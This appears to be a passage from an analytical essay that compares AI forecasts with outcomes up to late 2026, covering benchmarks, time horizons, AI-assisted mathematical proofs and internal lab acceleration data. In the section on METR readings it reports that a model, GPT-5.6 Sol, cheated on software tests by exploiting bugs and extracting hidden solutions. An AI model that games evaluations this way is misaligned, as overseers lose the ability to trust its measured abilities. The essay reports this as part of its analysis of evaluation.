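| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four questions weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all four surprises. The superforecasters' errors are better described as one large mistake, underestimating those models, which affected all four forecasts. If the questions had been independent and the superforecasters' probabilities right, all four surprises would have happened together about once in 32,000 tries.

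The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend.

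### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest asked the public to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 people who answered were unusually confident in AI, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
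|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems with known answers | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
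| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

People who expected fast progress predicted benchmark scores well, though they overestimated progress on SWE-bench. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure, but the three companies' revenue also grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

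In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared predictions from a wider set of forecasters with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, to which he belongs. The institute has published some of the same comparisons in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and its later update on timelines.

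| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd 32%, most other panellists lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

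A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of time horizons at an 80% success rate between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was an hour and a half, but METR published a figure twice as high before the survey closed. Superforecasters, who had previously been more cautious than experts, now expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, while experts expected one by 2030.

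The programming result is less solid. The institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the institute's panel had predicted 14% for the following year, while Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. The set of problems changes, which may explain the difference. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points, so one model's luck can make a panel's forecast look far too low.

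Todd was scoring his own predictions as well as other people's, and he had some interest in the result because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He does count his own misses, which he blames partly on misreading benchmark scores. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who thinks in points expects 8% a year later, while one who thinks in doublings expects 16%. He also hadn't known whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he had often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

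His claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong for 2025, because AI Digest's forecasters came close on the benchmarks, but it fits 2026 better.

The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own test by July 2026.

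### Mathematics

The largest recorded error is about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven. Murphy and colleagues found that the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or helping to, by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the bottom quartile of answers at 30% and the top at 81%. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it soon, and Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

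On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system found that it can, in a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents reached the solution in 88 hours, according to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem*. The proof uses a flow pushed by a smooth outside force, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's formulation of the problem allows, but it doesn't settle what happens without that force.

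On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge adapted a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler, related problem. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

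Both teams wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the famous problem and not an easier one.

Within a day, the outside groups that maintain Lean and its library of theorems, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the roughly 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checking programs, in case one had a bug. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the statement matches Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions to Lean's three standard axioms. Some further checks were still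 running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), but the completed ones had found no errors.

James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that nobody yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The newsletter thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to understand.

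The Navier–Stokes proof has had less outside confirmation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, though more scrutiny was still to come. More than two months later, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it.

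The Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted neither proof. Its rules require publication, then a wait of at least two years, then general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December it hadn't decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize, because he relied heavily on Claude. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money.

The Riemann proof is therefore very probably correct, and the Navier–Stokes proof probably is too. Alpöge chose the approach for the Riemann proof, so one could call it a joint achievement rather than the machine's alone. This objection matters less for Navier–Stokes, where the agents did most of the searching. Unless both proofs turn out to be wrong, the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

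Todd expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and many sceptics relied on the same distinction. The gap turned out to be small in mathematics, but it may well be larger in fields like medicine, where, as Gautam Mukunda pointed out, new ideas depend on slow experiments.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events, and some that held

Company leaders' dates have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were:

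- Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei's forecast in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Geoffrey Hinton's forecast in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within about five years

The site picks the loudest claims, so these five cases can't establish a success rate. But they fit poorly with Todd's view that leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months takes six to eighteen months. That is a small error for a product promised for next year, but if the same factor applied to a promise of AGI in five years, it could take up to fifteen years.

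Enthusiasts who were not executives also made wrong predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance to one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium problem in 2025, and that the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that AGI, by his own definition, would arrive by the end of that year. McLau was wrong by about eight months. The same page credits Marcus with correctly forecasting that no system would manage more than four of a list of demanding tasks by the end of 2025.

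On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates for self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. He thought the industry's promises were far too early, and he was largely right about self-driving cars, which companies had talked of making available to everyone by about 2020. But he also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose their own pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even in part of a city. Waymo was selling such rides in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks stresses that staff can help the cars remotely, but his prediction still looks too pessimistic.

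People seem to be better at predicting technology than at predicting what society will do with it. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and gives itself 57%, counting partial successes as half. In the reports up to 2024, its predictions scored 63% on research but only 38% each on geopolitics and investment.

Forecasts that AI would have little effect on the wider economy have held. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. The surprise about revenue is consistent with this, because $100 billion a year is only about a third of one per cent of American output. The forecast was also fairly safe, since national employment rarely changes much in a year or two.

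### From benchmarks to AGI

Most of the forecasting errors from 2022 to 2026 were underestimates of AI progress on tests. They are good reason to doubt a late date for AGI that assumes slow progress on tests, but it is much less clear how much earlier the date should be.

In AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but their forecasts were no more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions similarly had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. So short-term accuracy hasn't yet shown which group's views of the distant future deserve more trust.

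One explanation is that forecasters disagree about what benchmarks measure. Eli Lifland co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects AGI to take decades. Erdil can still expect test scores to rise as fast as Lifland does, because he thinks the scores are a poor guide to how close AGI is, so a surprisingly good result on FrontierMath gives him little reason to change his mind.

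He would have more reason to if AI began to do well at messy work. RE-Bench is meant to track how well AI systems do AI research, but its tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike a project with millions of lines of code and several people changing them at once. A system could beat experts at every RE-Bench task and still be unable to run such a project.

Before 2026, sceptics could reasonably cite AI's failure to solve any famous open problem as a sign of how far it had to go. Those who now adopt Erdil's position, that solving such problems proves little about AGI, give up that argument. They should also have said beforehand which achievements would prove more, because otherwise no result could count against their forecast.

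The 2022 tournament did include one question about AGI itself, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, it would be strong evidence that the superforecasters' caution was a mistake, since the experts gave that outcome nine times the probability. If he doesn't, the result would only slightly favor the superforecasters, who gave that outcome 99% against the experts' 91%.

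## Measured progress and evidence from inside the laboratories

Forecasters can also measure how fast AI systems are improving and extrapolate. By late 2026, two sets of measurements supported different conclusions. Tests on software tasks, together with data that Anthropic showed to outside assessors, led one group of forecasters to expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027. Records of everyday work at OpenAI and Google suggested that AI agents still failed at one in five jobs that would take a person about 15 minutes.

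### How METR builds a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a clear goal, and a program can check the result.
2. It hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
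3. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task, and reviewers check the successes for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.

The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs and *p* is the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*), so if *β* is 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%.

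An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes tasks several times faster than a person would, so the horizon isn't how long the agent works. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help with only some of its failures.

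The people METR times are also new to each task. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Readings up to sixteen hours

The table gives 50% horizons from METR's chart, as collected in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). It also includes a later figure for Claude Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

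| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and noted that it might have shortened. More recent accounts usually give about four months.

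The newest measurements are too uncertain to establish how fast the horizon is growing. If Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, the horizon doubled every 3.4 months over the fourteen months from o1 to Opus 4.6. But Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean a doubling every 4.8 months, and the high end every 2.1 months.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and it was running out of tasks that models couldn't do. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so a lucky or unlucky run on one of them could change the estimate a lot. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated, exploiting bugs in the tests and extracting hidden solutions. According to The Decoder,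 its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts those attempts, and METR trusts none of these values.

The 80% horizon suffers less from this problem. Mythos Preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes, well inside the range that METR's tasks cover.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring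 philosophical arguments.

### What human time leaves out

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but object to rating difficulty by human time at all. The time a task takes a person is certainly not always a good guide to how hard it is for a machine. A calculator does in a microsecond what takes a person minutes, and language models could write working programs when they still miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

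Marcus returned to the subject in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, when METR published its figure for Mythos Preview. He points out that the figure requires success only half the time, so it does not measure reliability, the lack of which he considers the main weakness of these systems, and that the tasks cover only software. He also suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools that developers added around the models, such as programs that run and check code, and doubts that larger models alone would continue it.

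Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are so unlike real work. A program scores the tasks, they involve no other people or agents, and few of them penalize mistakes. He adds that METR's figures for how long humans take to do the tasks come from a very small and biased sample.

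Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans affect the estimated horizons more than their growth rate. If every figure were five times too long, correcting them would cut every horizon to a fifth but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change only if the proportional error grew with task length. Suppose the figures were right for ten-minute tasks, but an expert could finish the supposed ten-hour tasks in one hour. A measured rise in the horizon from ten minutes to ten hours would then be a rise to only one hour, and a measured doubling time of four months would become about nine.

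That kind of error is plausible, because knowing a project probably saves more time on a long job than a short one. METR says its times are likely too high for this reason. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures progress more broadly with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability, using the values that best fit all the results. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

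These figures are consistent with METR's. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months.

Both measures favour tasks with answers that a computer can check, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three metrics, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on these fields, where a model can be trained by trial and error because a program can check its answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that can't be checked this way.

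### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Most measurements come from outside the companies, which often have better models than they have released. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic showed METR's staff benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys. METR's staff also held about 15 interviews, and they published their conclusions on 5 November.

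thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings at length. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had thus made about two years' progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR's overall judgement was that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

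METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. People at Anthropic told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in this view.

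Employees reported much larger gains in surveys. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing.

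A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. By Amdahl's law, a company that did 55% of its work 12 times faster and the rest at the old speed would double its pace. A large speed-up for individuals is therefore a poor guide to how soon the next model will arrive.

METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

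Outsiders must therefore take much of this on trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. METR also does not seem to have sought this result. thezvi reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

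The numbers that Anthropic included give better reasons for doubt. The ratio of 1.9 depends on the earlier growth rate, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually low for Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. Naam thinks much of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. If so, Anthropic could have doubled its pace without the whole field speeding up much. OpenAI's internal figure of 16.4 points a year is only 1.17 times Epoch's 14, though the two cover different periods.

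The ratio is also valid only if a point near the top of the index means as much as a point lower down. Benchmarks show fairly reliably which of two AI models is better, but the size of the gap is harder to measure and depends on the statistical model that produces the index.

### Whether AI or money caused the speed-up

Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They leave open how much AI contributed.

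This conflicts less with METR's account than it seems. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Spending on agents counts as a contribution from both AI and money. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September.

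Progress could keep accelerating if better agents do more research for the same money, but the acceleration can't last if it needs spending to keep growing like that. Another twelve months of 62% growth would bring spending to nearly $800,000 a day for each researcher. Falling prices for running a given model could offset some of this, but companies would still run into limits on chips and money.

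### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, which had produced the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

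They start by separating AI's contribution from the rest. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. They then estimate a date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
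| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's own model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds progress up 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

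If the last model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, it gives a later date, because this rules out runs with very fast growth. After weighing all this, each forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. That standard is close to Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so few detailed published forecasts put superintelligence earlier.

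*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed the intelligence explosion in 2027, but the project's dates have since moved a good deal. At the end of 2025 the project released a new model in which full automation of coding came about three years later than in its earlier one. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the project's forecasters, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November the whole group had returned to a forecast of 2027.

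Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence arrives, and the group explains its reasons openly. But its date moved by years within eighteen months and could easily move again. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks in the table, since most of them start from figures about one company and two rely at least partly on what its staff say about themselves.

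The surprise is a further reason for caution. Before November, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up that month below 4%. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping the runs that matched METR's figure. That is sensible if the model's structure is right and something unlikely happened, but if the structure is wrong or METR's estimate is too high, the runs they kept may be the misleading ones. They also looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

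OpenAI's own target is later than these forecasts. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI also said that it had just reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

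### Everyday work at OpenAI and Google

In the same post, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents succeed at the jobs its researchers give them, and in November it added more months and detail. For jobs that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI reports that agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. For jobs of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

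OpenAI had an AI system classify the sessions, and its figures for human time are estimates, whereas METR paid people to do its tasks and timed them. But OpenAI's sessions were real jobs, with the unclear instructions and half-broken tools that METR's tests leave out.

Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. Ideas still came mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6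 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights.

Naam used the data to estimate how long a job can be before agents fail more than one time in five. He got 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He got nine minutes for Google, using a similar chart it published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Extending METR's results with the ECI predicts horizons 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google figure. METR has remarked that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, but that would explain only part of the gap.

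Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks that AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Lifland and colleagues find that AI's contribution to research speed is five months ahead of the same scenario. Both could be right, because agents might speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks that people assign and check, even if they could not be left to do a long one unsupervised.

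### How fast the real-world horizon is growing

If time horizons grow exponentially, starting from a much shorter one delays a forecast only modestly. METR's last firm figure for 80% success was about three hours, nearly 12 times Naam's 16 minutes. Closing that gap would take 3.5 doublings, or 14 months at one doubling every four months. Even a 33-fold gap would take only 20 months to close. Naam accepts this point, but his more important claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing far more slowly than METR's, a finding that covers June to October at 80% success.

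OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, *h* and *β*. The two success rates for each month are enough to calculate both if jobs of two to four hours are treated as taking 2.8 hours and jobs of four to eight hours as taking 5.7.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
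| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents at OpenAI improved almost as fast as METR's trend would predict at 50% success, but barely improved at 80%. *β* fell from 1.0 to about 0.66, so agents gained more on long jobs than on short ones. The 80% figures are unreliable because the calculation extends the curve from long jobs to much shorter ones, and their closeness to Naam's adjusted 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how one set of data can support both sides.

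One explanation is that agents are still unreliable and make careless mistakes on jobs of any length. Another is that nobody could complete some of the requests. If 20% of requests were impossible or hopelessly vague, an agent could reach an 80% success rate only by succeeding at all the rest. If 15% were, it would need to succeed at 94% of the rest. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, and he says that different assumptions about them don't change his conclusions much.

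Researchers also choose which jobs to give agents, and their choices change. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that this may explain part of the improvement. The measured gains may be too large because researchers have learned what agents are good at, or too small because they trust better agents with harder jobs of the same length.

The next table shows how long it would take to reach an 80% horizon of one working month, taken as 167 hours. The growth rate affects this time far more than the starting point does.

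| Starting point | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours 6 minutes | Just under 2 years | About 9 years |
| 16 minutes | About 3 years | Nearly 15 years |

At the faster rate, Naam's lower starting point delays the date for month-long tasks by little more than a year, while at the slower rate that date falls in the mid-2030s even from METR's starting point. Seven months of data from one company, which has changed its method between reports, aren't enough to show which rate is right.

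80% also may not be the right standard. It is much too low for work such as accounting, where mistakes can do serious damage or be hard to notice. Where checking is easy, a low success rate can be enough. A mathematician with a program that verifies proofs can throw away a thousand bad ones, and OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes proof in a field where such checking is possible. AI research is a mixture, because a test can show in minutes whether code runs, but it may take weeks and a lot of computing power to learn whether an idea improves a large model.

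### Abilities that may be missing

Some sceptics doubt that current methods can keep advancing on either line, because they think the systems lack something that more training of the same kind won't supply. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. He said current systems lack, among other things, continual learning, which is the ability to remember and build on what they are told or find out on the job. Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a proper model of the physical world and can't plan as people and animals do, and he left Meta to work on a different design. Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, and he sees the tools around recent models as a step in that direction.

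These claims are about a method, so what they imply about dates depends on how soon researchers can find a better one. Karpathy expects the missing pieces to come, and even his ten-year estimate, which many people in AI considered pessimistic, ends in 2035. If Marcus is right, progress may even be faster, because developers are already adding the tools he recommends.

A more specific reason to expect a slowdown comes from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the progress in code and mathematics. Since late 2024, developers have rapidly increased the computing power they use for it, which was possible because it began as a small part of the total. Once it takes up most of a training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. A doubling time measured during that rapid increase would then be too short to extrapolate. METR's assessors saw no such limit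 at Anthropic for the next twelve months, but most of the evidence they reviewed is not public.

So far, the evidence about judgement mostly favours the sceptics. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing which ideas are worth testing. One specialist in training models, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agreed but was not at all sure that this advantage would last.

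Continual learning is harder to assess because METR's tests, which compare an agent with a person on their first day, barely measure it. An employee who has spent six months on a project knows its history, its quirks and whom to ask, whereas an agent without lasting memory starts over each time. Developers can have agents keep notes to read later, but nobody has shown how far this can replace real learning. A direct test would give an agent and a new employee the same project for six months and compare how much each had improved since the first week.

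## Whether a distant date would justify waiting

Suppose that the sceptics are right about the date, and superintelligence is still several decades away. The remaining question is whether preparation can wait.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The computer scientist Andrew Ng gave the best-known argument for waiting in an interview with the website Fusion, published by February 2015 and reproduced in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng had built AI systems at Google and was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he did not try to stop AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not "work on combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Mars might have too many people in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

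His two reasons were that evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away and that he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant. The second reason, like Michael Littman's comparison with airbags, could apply even if the date were much closer.

When the interviewer asked about the next forty years, Ng didn't give a date but said that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on more matching English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Machines still need much more text than people do, but they now translate well enough for most everyday purposes, so the gap in performance was a poor guide to how much time was left.

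Ng repeated the comparison for years. Fortune (2016) reported that at a conference in March 2016 he added that he didn't object to people starting committees to study killer robots, but he didn't want to be on one. In a later version, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he talks about "evil superintelligence" and points out that people haven't even landed on Mars. His remark about committees suggests that he was mostly explaining how he spent his own time. An engineer can sensibly leave a problem to others without believing that nobody should work on it.

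### What early work might waste

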